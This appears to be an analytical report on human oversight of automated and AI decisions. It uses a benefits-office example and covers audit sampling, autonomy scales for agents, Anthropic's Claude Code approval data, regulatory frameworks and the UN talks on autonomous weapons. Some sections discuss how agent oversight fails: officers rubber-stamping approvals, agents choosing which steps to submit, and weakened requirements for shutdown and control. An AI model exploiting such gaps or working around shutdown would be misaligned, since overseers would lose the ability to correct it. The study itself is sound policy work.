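| Inquiry | Ask officers how they review a file | Officers may describe the procedure instead of what they do |
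| Observation | Watch officers at work | Officers may take more care while someone is watching |
| Inspection | Read notes, logs and saved payslips | Officers can write a plausible note without checking anything |
| Re-performance | Review the same files independently and compare the results | The auditor may share the officer's mistake if both use the same data |

Under the standard, an auditor can never conclude from inquiry alone that a control is effective. In the Uber drivers' case, the first court relied on something close to inquiry, while the appeal judges wanted what an auditor would call inspection. An auditor might also have independently investigated a sample of the blocked accounts and compared the results with those of Uber's team.

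Re-performance works best when there is a right answer. For example, the auditor can establish whether the applicant still had her job on the day the office refused her claim. But if the officer had to decide whether someone had a good reason for leaving a job, two competent people could reach different conclusions from the same file. Whether the auditor agrees with the officer would then be weak evidence of whether the officer had done her work.

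Testing over a longer period provides more evidence than testing over a shorter one. AS 2201 also directs auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them. If the auditor always examined files from March, an officer who knew this could be careful only in that month.

### Sixty approvals without a failure

An auditor cannot re-perform every review, so most tests use a sample. Suppose officers confirm 12,000 recommendations a year, and the auditor picks 60 at random and finds that the officer reviewed each one properly. This result is only limited evidence that officers properly reviewed the other 11,940.

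If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that a randomly chosen approval is sound is 1 − *p*. The chance that all 60 are sound is (1 − *p*)^60. At 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the one at which a clean sample has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

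The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 4.9%, or about 580 failed reviews a year. To bring that upper limit below 1%, the auditor would need 299 approvals without a failure.

Real audits use samples of about this size. Under GAO's manual, an auditor who tests 45 items from a large population and finds no failures can conclude with 90% confidence that no more than 5% of the items deviate from the control. An auditor who plans to accept one failure needs a sample of 78. When the organisation's own controls are ineffective, GAO raises the confidence level for tests of compliance with the law to 95% and the minimum sample to 58. An auditor who finds too many failures cannot add more items and apply the same tables again.

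The calculation also depends on what counts as a failure. One of GAO's examples of a failure is an invoice that no authorised person has approved and initialled. Under a similar definition, every refusal where the officer clicked "confirm" would pass. The auditor could then say with 95% confidence that officers had clicked "confirm" at least 95.1% of the time, but would not know whether they had read the files.

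A stricter definition would count every wrong recommendation that the officer let through. But if wrong recommendations are rare, a review that misses most of them may still pass. In the earlier example, officers correct 5 of the 50 wrong recommendations among 1,000. The other 45 become wrong decisions, which is 4.5% of all files. GAO's auditors generally tolerate a deviation rate of 5% in compliance tests, so the review would be acceptable by that standard even though it misses 90% of the wrong recommendations.

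A sample of 60 files would contain on average only three wrong recommendations, so the auditor would learn little about how officers handle them. About one such sample in sixteen would contain no uncorrected errors. To measure the error-catch rate, the auditor needs many files in which the recommendation is known to be wrong. One way to get them is to plant errors.

### What the AI standards require

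The general standards for managing AI call for human oversight but set no minimum level of performance for auditors to check it against. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for AI management systems, and independent bodies can certify organisations against it. Its guidance suggests using human reviewers who check a system's outputs and have the authority to override them. The organisation selects the controls it needs and justifies leaving others out. A certificate is therefore evidence that the organisation manages its AI in an orderly way, not that its reviewers catch a particular share of errors. The companion vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989 of 2022, defines terms and describes levels of automation but includes no test of human review.

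The US National Institute of Standards and Technology released the first version of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It advises organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, and to distinguish the roles of people who use a system from those of people who oversee it. The US Government Accountability Office's 2021 accountability framework for AI is closer to an audit programme. It is organised around governance, data, performance and monitoring, and suggests questions and procedures for auditors, including some for checking whether an agency has defined procedures for human supervision.

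The Institute of Internal Auditors published its first AI auditing framework in 2017 and has since revised it. The first version treated the "human factor" largely as a source of risk, because human error and bias can spoil an AI system's results. Adding a person therefore doesn't always make a decision safer. But none of these frameworks sets a minimum error-catch rate or a minimum sample of reviews. An auditor can use them to check whether oversight exists, but needs another source for a test of whether it works.

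*Understanding algorithms*, a 2021 study by the Dutch national audit office, the Netherlands Court of Audit, included an audit framework for algorithms. The court had developed it because the government had no set of basic requirements. The auditors then applied the framework to nine algorithms in use at nine organisations, choosing them partly for their impact on citizens and the risk of irresponsible use. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that only three met all the basic requirements.

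One of the nine algorithms helps to award housing benefit. If an application meets all the conditions, the system pays automatically. If it does not, or if this is unclear, an official reviews the application and decides. This division of work is sensible because no one loses money without a person looking at the case. Yet the benefits department was exposed to risk because its general IT controls were not in order. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. In such an organisation, a log showing that an official approved a refusal may be poor evidence, because nobody can be sure who was able to change the data or the log.

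Systems that only advised were not always better controlled than those that made decisions. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) lists the system that assesses whether people are medically fit to drive among the three that passed, although it makes decisions partly automatically. The police system for forecasting where and when incidents are likely failed, in part because the police did not check it for bias. That system produces forecasts for officers to act on and makes no decisions about individuals.

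The auditors also looked at an algorithm for checking passport photographs. The office responsible had outsourced the algorithm's development and management, and could not independently verify that it assessed photograph quality correctly. Staff there could have had full power to override the algorithm and still lacked a sound basis for knowing when to do so. New York's bias audits, by contrast, cover a hiring tool's results but not how recruiters use them.

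The court did not conclude that officials should work without algorithms. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

### American banks lose their advice on overrides

Bank regulators have long paid attention to cases where staff override a model. The OCC (1997), the US regulator of national banks, warned that excessive overrides could undermine a credit-scoring model. The OCC (2011) took a more balanced view in guidance it developed jointly with the Federal Reserve. The guidance said banks should examine why staff had overridden a model and "track and analyze override performance". It added that a model probably needed revision if overrides were frequent or consistently improved the results.

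This advice treats an override as a prediction that a bank can check. Suppose a model recommends refusing 100 loan applicants because it predicts that 20 would default, but staff lend to all 100 and only 5 default. The staff had information that the model lacked. If 25 default, their judgment made things worse. The bank can check only the overrides that approve a loan, because when it refuses someone against the model's advice, it never finds out whether she would have repaid.

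The 2011 guidance also warned that users might not question a model that had little effect on their own results, and were less likely to challenge outcomes that benefited them. A benefits officer whose manager counts completed files has a similar reason to accept recommendations. The guidance therefore advised banks to seek criticism from people outside the business line that used the model.

In April 2026 the regulators withdrew both documents (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis of a model by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to bring about change. This analysis does not cover each decision that staff make with the model, and the new guidance contains no advice on tracking overrides. The guidance is also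 explicitly unenforceable, and the regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

The guidance mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own, because both are new and changing quickly. It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A bank that has a language model draft its loan recommendations would therefore have to work out suitable controls itself. The OCC said the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

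### A control that works as described

The main objection to the auditors' approach is that an organisation can pass by describing a control that is easy to meet. If the benefits office writes that an officer will confirm each recommendation within two days, an auditor may find that officers did so in all 60 sampled cases. In Australia's aged care system, assessors could reliably follow a procedure that gives them no power to change the tool's classification, and an auditor could report that they followed it without asking whether they should have that power.

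AS 2201 partly prevents this, because it requires a control to satisfy an objective as well as operate as described. Auditors choose to test a control because it addresses a risk, not because the company calls it "human oversight". But in an audit of financial reporting, the risk is a material misstatement in the accounts. Refusing one eligible applicant is far too small an error to be material, and a control designed to prevent overpayments might work perfectly while the office refuses people who qualify. The auditor would need a different objective, such as preventing wrongful refusals. Someone else has to set that objective, because choosing whom the review should protect is a legal or political decision.

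Defenders of the approach can reply that the legal tests of meaningful involvement already set a suitable objective but lack a way to show whether organisations meet it. The ICO's advice to keep records helps, but an auditor can go further by stating in advance what would count as a failure, drawing a sample that the office did not choose, and redoing the reviews. Such an audit also partly answers the complaint that courts judge human involvement only after the fact. Under AS 2201, the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to catch an error, not on whether an error has occurred. An auditor could therefore report an inadequate review in the benefits office before the applicant with the old salary received her letter.

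This reply is convincing if the law sets the objective and the auditor tests against it. If an office claims that its officers make the decisions, a regulator could require it to show how many wrong refusals they catch, with a stated margin of error. An office that could show only 60 signatures would then have to treat its refusals as automated.

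## AI policy grades how much autonomy a system has been given

An auditor can test an officer's review only if the benefits office has left the officer something to review. Much of AI policy starts with that choice of how much to leave to a person, and treats deciding as a matter of degree. It grades systems by their autonomy, meaning how far an organisation lets them run without a person, and calls for stronger safeguards at the higher grades.

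One attraction of this approach is that the office can determine its grade from the software's settings before the first claim arrives, whereas Uber had to wait for a court to decide whether its reviewers had been meaningfully involved.

### Ten levels and four functions

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at MIT, devised the best-known scale in 1978 while studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated its ten levels in 2000, roughly as follows:

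1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if she asks.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it determines that she should know.
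10. It decides and does everything, and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for telling a decision from advice, because it changes what happens if the person does nothing. If the officer goes home ill, the 200 proposed refusals wait for her at level 5, but at level 6 they go out when her time to object runs out. An outsider can check this by watching what the software does when nobody answers, without asking what the officer was thinking. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what she learns afterwards.

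A single number is too crude for most real systems, so *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) grades four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The benefits office's software rates high on the first two because it gathers the records and calculates the score by itself. It is at level 5 on choosing because it proposes one outcome and waits for a click. After the click, the payment system sends the money or the letter automatically.

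The scoring model could be replaced with a language model that summarises each file in three sentences. This model would be at the bottom of the scale for choosing because it proposes nothing, but near the top for analysis because it determines which facts the officer reads. If the summary leaves out the lost job, the officer will probably make the wrong decision, even though she is free to choose.

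A regulator who graded only how far the software makes the choice would have no concerns about this tool. Grading all four functions would show how much of the work the software does, but the 2000 paper gives no formula for combining the grades, and a law with a single threshold would need one. The paper proposed setting the level of each function by its effects on people, such as workload, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the system's reliability and how harmful a wrong outcome would be.

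Some scales include levels between advising and deciding. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) lists a ten-level scale for robots in which "decision support" is the fifth level and "automated decision making" is the eighth. "Blended decision making" and "rigid system" are between them.

### When the approver becomes an observer

The older scales mostly describe one task at a time, but an AI agent works through many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the role left to the user.

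| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do parts of the task, and the user can take over the agent's part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, but asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent plans and acts, and turns to the user only if it is stuck or needs a signature for something consequential |
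| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its logs or switch it off |

In the paper's running example, an agent writes a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At level 3, where the user is a consultant, the agent might ask her what she wants from the report, while at level 4, where she is an approver, it picks a format itself and asks her to confirm it.

The user changes from an approver to an observer when none of the agent's actions has to wait for her. An approver can reject one step and let the rest continue, but an observer can't give the agent any input and can only use an emergency switch that stops all of its activity. In the benefits office, an approver could hold back the letter that uses the applicant's old salary, while an observer who noticed the same mistake could stop it only by shutting down the agent for everyone.

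Sheridan and Verplank's sixth level has no obvious place on this scale. An agent that sends a refusal letter after an hour unless the officer objects does not need her approval, but she can still stop that individual letter.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple calculator run unattended all day. In their framework the user can also be another AI agent, so a level 4 rating doesn't establish that a human approved anything. A law meant to protect applicants would have to add a requirement for human approval.

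*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' internal agents by risk, adopts the five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. Level numbers mean little without the name of the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one in which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and acts only when a person calls on it. On the scale above, "consultant" refers to the user instead, and the agent takes the initiative.

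### One permission, many choices

Suppose the benefits office tells an agent to process the month's 1,000 applications. The agent finds that the declared income of the applicant who has lost her job doesn't match her tax record. It could ask her for a payslip, write to her former employer or assume that the tax record is right. Then it has to choose what to put in the letter. The officer who gave the instruction made none of these choices, but her permission covers them all. Whether a person decided therefore depends on which step is being considered.

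The office could require approval for each action. If the agent takes ten steps per file, officers would get 10,000 requests a month, or almost 28 hours of work at ten seconds each. They would see the letter before it went out, but they might not know that the agent had earlier chosen to trust the tax record unless the request mentioned it.

Officers could instead approve the whole task by reading the agent's plan before it starts. A careful officer might notice that the plan has no step for requesting recent payslips and add one. This could help hundreds of applicants, but she would not have considered any of them individually.

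A third possibility is a standing permission for a category of actions, such as sending refusals to everyone with a score of 70 or above. This works much like the manager's threshold. Under the ICO's draft guidance, choices made before a case arises are not human involvement in that case, so refusals under a standing permission would probably be automated decisions, even if someone had considered the permission carefully.

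People use all three kinds of approval with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The company suspects that many people approve single actions by reflex. That is plausible, but most of those actions were probably routine and safe, while a plan leaves more room for disagreement. The higher rejection rate for plans therefore does not show that people catch more errors in them.

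Standing permissions can also be broader than they sound. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let Claude Code run certain commands without asking. About 5% had allowed any command. Another 43% had allowed anything written in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad in practice, because a short Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

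On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began to change the default for individual and team subscribers so that new sessions use an automated check to review actions instead of asking the user about each one. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Customers who had never opened the settings therefore had a more autonomous agent than before, and a grade an office recorded in July could be out of date by September.

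### What developers can measure

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how much freedom people gave its agents over time. New users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

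Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical about the same figures, saying these users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are defensible, since the intervention rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

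The reasons users interrupt Claude are more informative than the rate, because many interruptions have nothing to do with catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. About 11% of its stops were requests for approval or confirmation, and 35% offered the user a choice between approaches. This is useful, but it makes the person's role depend on the agent deciding when to ask, since an approver cannot reject a step that the agent never submits. Feng and colleagues see the same difficulty at level 4, because an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential.

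People were less involved in more complex tasks. Among customers who built their own products on Anthropic's models, 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none. However, a customer's staff might review the results later, and Anthropic could not see those reviews.

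How long an agent works before stopping is a weaker measure of autonomy, because a faster model would finish the same job sooner and appear less autonomous even if nobody supervised it more closely. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

In September 2026, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models. People still oversaw the work Claude led, but they could have approved each experiment or only read the results, so we can't tell from the figure whether the researchers were approvers or observers.

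An earlier internal test at Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test measured ability rather than delegation, since a laboratory could have a model that chooses well and still require a researcher to make every choice.

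### Singapore, Microsoft and the ICO

Singapore's government guidance uses levels of this kind. Its minister for digital development launched a framework for AI agents from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) on 22 January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) emphasised that humans remain ultimately accountable. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the five user roles into four levels of human involvement and drops the consultant. At the most autonomous level, the agent needs no approval, though the organisation may audit its actions afterwards.

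The framework separates autonomy from "action-space", the range of things an agent has permission to do. An agent that can read the benefits database but not change it may work unsupervised without refusing anyone, while another that follows a detailed script might have the power to stop payments. IMDA treats autonomy as making errors more likely, and the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions as affecting how much harm an error does. This is better than a single scale because the applicant's main concern is whether the agent can refuse her.

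The framework suggests requiring human approval before high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users could add their own limits, for instance on large purchases. Approval requests should be short and clear, and letting the person edit a complicated plan may be better than offering only yes or no.

The framework's examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. Read literally, they cover all 1,000 of the benefits office's files, since each ends in a payment or a letter. The officer would again have one minute per file, although according to the framework, continuous human oversight of all agents' work becomes impractical at scale. An office could avoid this by requiring approval only for payments above a certain amount, but a similar exception for refusals would be much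 harder to justify.

In February, Anthropic argued that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and step in, rather than require them to approve every action. This makes sense for programming, because developers can test code before they release it and undo most changes. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible. But its example of an irreversible action was sending an email to a customer. Sending a refusal letter is much the same, so Singapore's checkpoint is the better rule for that step.

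Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, sets rules for the model's behaviour instead of levels for the user. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal reported that month, in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, that the company had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027. Accepting shutdown preserves the one power that even an observer has, but it doesn't give anyone a say in whether the model refuses a particular request.

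British regulators have so far insisted that existing law applies to agents, whatever their level of autonomy. In January 2026 the ICO wrote that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop or use. ICO official Richard Nevinson said in October that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as quoted in Stan (2026), *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

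On 8 October the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 37-page document sets out what the ICO expects and what evidence it wants on six themes, including automated decision-making, transparency and accountability. The document is not binding, but the responses will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. The ICO and three other British regulators described five levels of autonomy in a March paper. If the code uses such levels, it will have to specify how they relate to "meaningful human involvement", which is still the statutory test. A level 4 agent might meet that test for refusals that an officer approves but not for those she never sees.

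### Same settings, different offices

Two benefits offices might buy the same agent and set it to ask before every refusal. In one, officers open the file, compare the dates and sometimes ask for a payslip. In the other, they click "approve" as soon as the box appears. Both offices are at level 4 because the level describes the design, which is the same in both. The applicant with the old salary has a fair chance in the first office and almost none in the second.

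Feng and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4, and observe that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs no approval. They propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find that level, a tester would first let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then give it more and more help until it succeeded often enough. This test would measure how little help the agent needs, but not how much attention an officer with a long queue gives it.

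Supporters of autonomy levels can answer that organisations should measure the level in use. Anthropic describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, which depends on the model, the product and how people supervise it, rather than a fixed property of a system. Similarly, in the May version of Singapore's framework, IMDA now recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, to guard against automation bias. If the second office's logs showed officers approving every refusal within two seconds, a regulator could treat its agent as working at level 5, regardless of its settings.

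This reply has merit, but the best published figures come from a company that sells the agents and used some of those figures to justify a change to its own product. The figures are also mostly about software, where a developer can often find out within minutes whether the code works, whereas a benefits officer may never learn that she wrongly refused someone.

Some of these gaps are easier to close in a benefits office than in a software company. The office knows which actions the agent put to an officer, which the agent took under a standing permission, and which refusals were later overturned on appeal. If the ICO's code required the office to record these separately, a regulator could at least establish which of the 200 refusals the agent had put to an officer first.

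## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

Even if every refusal goes to an officer before it is issued, she may not control any of them. Campaigners against autonomous weapons faced the same problem more than a decade ago. They called what was missing "meaningful human control", and the term has since been applied to other kinds of AI.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after a treaty provision that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The British government had promised that its weapons would always remain under human control. In *Killer Robots*, a briefing of April 2013, the group replied that the government should explain what it meant by control, and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. It later argued that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control,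 and that someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not in control.

Richard Moyes of Article 36 preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" because what is appropriate depends on the context. Article 36 listed things that control would need, such as predictable technology, accurate information for the user and a system of accountability, but it did not have a theory of what control is.

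### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, adapts an account of control from the debate about free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that a person controls an action if it comes from a process that is her own and that responds to reasons. A woman walking to work is in control because she would turn back if she saw smoke coming from her house, whereas a sleepwalker on the same route is not, because he would carry on.

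Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to people and machines working together. Their first condition, tracking, requires the behaviour of the whole system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The software does not have to understand those reasons. In the benefits office, the reason for refusing a claim is that the applicant has too much income, so the outcome should change if she loses her job. Tracking failed for the applicant whose tax record still showed her old salary, because the model and the officer together refused her just as they would have if she had still been employed.

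The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others can rightly hold her responsible for them. She need not be the person at the screen. Philosophers often use the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is still to blame, because the crash traces back to his choice to drink before driving.

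A decision traces back only to someone who understood what she was taking responsibility for. Suppose the manager who set the threshold at 70 knew that the tax data could be a year old, expected some wrong refusals and accepted that she would have to answer for them. The refusal then traces back to her, although she never saw the file. But if she bought the model without asking about the data, and the supplier knew about the data but not that officers would have one minute per file, nobody understood enough. Under the authority view, the decision would still be the officer's, because the officer's name is on the letter.

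### Control without an approver

The officer with one minute per file is "in the loop" because no letter goes out until she clicks to approve it. But the refusal does not respond to the lost job, and she does not know how old the tax data is. If nobody else in the office or at the supplier understands the process either, the process fails both conditions even though a person approves every case.

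A car's airbag is the reverse. It inflates within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, too fast for a driver to approve it. In the 1990s, American airbags killed some children and small adults because they inflated with enough force to protect an unbelted man of average size. Many later designs sense a small passenger's weight and inflate with less force or not at all. Engineers made the airbag respond better to the reason for having one, protecting whoever is in the seat, without giving the driver a larger role. They and the manufacturer can answer for how it works.

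A benefits office could do something similar. Its software might use current payroll data, ask each applicant to confirm her income before refusing her, and pass any mismatch to an official. The head of the service might have tested the software on old cases, know which circumstances it handles badly, and have the power to switch it off. No one would approve each ordinary refusal, but the software's decisions would respond to changes such as a lost job, and someone could answer for them.

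Under European data protection law, those refusals would probably still be solely automated, because no person was meaningfully involved in any of them. The two tests can give different results because they have different purposes. Tracking and tracing concern whether the people running a system control it. They do not give the applicant a hearing, which she may reasonably want even if the office controls its software well.

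### Four properties to inspect

In *Meaningful human control* (2022), Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to make the theory usable by engineers. They proposed four properties that a system under such control should have, using automated cars and AI-based hiring as examples. The table applies these properties to the benefits office.

| Property | What an inspector could look for |
|---|---|
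| People have defined the morally significant situations in which the system may operate, and it stays within them | A written list of the claims the model may score, and proof that it passes on the rest, such as claims from people who have just lost a job |
| People and AI have suitable and compatible representations of the task and of each other | Officers who know that 74 is a prediction about eligibility, and a model built on the same definition of income as the law |
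| A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system | No blame for an officer who had one minute and no access to payslips |
| Explicit links connect what the AI does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | A record leading from each refusal to whoever chose the model, the data and the threshold |

The first property is the most useful addition to the 2018 theory, because an office can define the boundary before it receives any claims. This property was missing in the applicant's case, where the model scored a claim without the current data needed to assess it. The third property makes it harder to use an officer as what Elish called a "moral crumple zone".

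An inspector can check much of this from documents and settings. The second property is harder to check, because she would have to find out what officers believe about the score while they are working, and a training certificate is poor evidence of that. The four properties also have no set thresholds for passing. An office whose model stays within its boundary in 97% of cases may or may not be under control, depending on what happens to the other 3%.

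### "Judgment" in Washington, "control" in Geneva

In 2024, ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in Ukraine and killed at least two combatants. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) quotes the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said AI identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If whoever launched the drones also knew this and accepted responsibility, the deaths trace back to someone who understood the weapon. Tracking is much more doubtful, because on Kokhanovskyy's description the drones would also have killed a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender.

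The US Department of Defense avoids the word "control" in its main rule on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no one level suits every situation. A commander can exercise this judgment by choosing when, where and why to launch a weapon, without approving each target. This requirement applies to the weapon's design, but the directive separately requires those who use the weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

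The wording may change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the Pentagon had not published one by late September, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026). The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not explain what that judgment would involve.

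Governments have also discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The discussions take place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, combined the two vocabularies by calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of a weapon comply with international law.

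The draft was more specific than the American directive about how to achieve this. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area and duration of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out autonomously. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, and people should be able to deactivate it in time. These measures mainly support tracking, because they keep the weapon within conditions that a commander has considered. Other measures, on training, understandable interfaces and a responsible chain of command, support tracing. None of the measures required a person to approve every attack, and a weapon still counted as autonomous if a person had set its target parameters in advance.

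The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after late changes. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the chair, Robert in den Bosch, moving four paragraphs, including those on the human role, to an informal session the evening before the last day. InternetUA's summary of a Washington Post investigation says that American and Russian delegates secured many deletions over about 15 hours, including requirements for the weapons to work predictably and reliably and for states to take account of ethical considerations. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that they also removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI.

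Without the ethical considerations, the main human reason that a weapon must track is legal compliance. The loss of predictability matters more, since a commander can hardly answer for effects she could not foresee. But a requirement of control and human judgement survived. So did a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, as the chair told delegates the following week in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He had earlier explained that actual understanding is difficult to ensure. Requiring only that people can understand the weapon is a concession, because tracing needs someone who does understand it, and even a manual that nobody has read would make it understandable.

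The adopted definition may make tracing harder too. It covers weapons and technology "operating together", whereas the December draft referred to a "functionally integrated" combination. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes a network in which one sensor finds a possible target, another component validates it and a third attacks it. These roles can change with the circumstances. The people responsible for each component might understand only their own part, so that nobody understands the whole network.

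By then 76 states had supported negotiations based on the group's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), although they meant versions from before the September deletions. The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a treaty supporter, describes how "negotiate" became "elaborate" at about 3:30 a.m. and how a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument by consensus. Governments will decide only after that whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross responded by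 repeating its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

### Too vague to enforce?

Critics can argue that governments agree on such phrases because nobody knows what they require. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) records that delegates were still debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in September 2025. A year later, Russia's delegate called human control important for complying with the law but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods, which would make a state unlikely to fall short of the standard it chose.

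The philosophical version has the same problem. Tracking requires a system to respond to the "relevant" reasons, but the people involved in a decision have different reasons. A minister may want to cut spending, an officer to finish her queue and an applicant to keep her home. Robodebt, for example, responded very well to the Australian government's wish to recover money. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) distinguish immediate reasons, such as a driver's intention to turn left, from more distant ones, such as her plan to get home or society's interest in safe roads. This distinction helps describe a conflict between reasons but does not settle which should take priority. The theory also sets no minimum for how reliably a system must respond, or how much the responsible person must understand.

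The best reply is that courts routinely enforce open standards. "Reasonable care" is no more exact than "meaningful control", yet judges apply it to surgeons and drivers, and over many cases people learn what it requires in each profession. Legislators can also settle whose reasons count. For a housing claim, the reasons that count are the conditions in the statute, regardless of how much money the minister wants to save. By the same rule, Robodebt fails the test of meaningful control.

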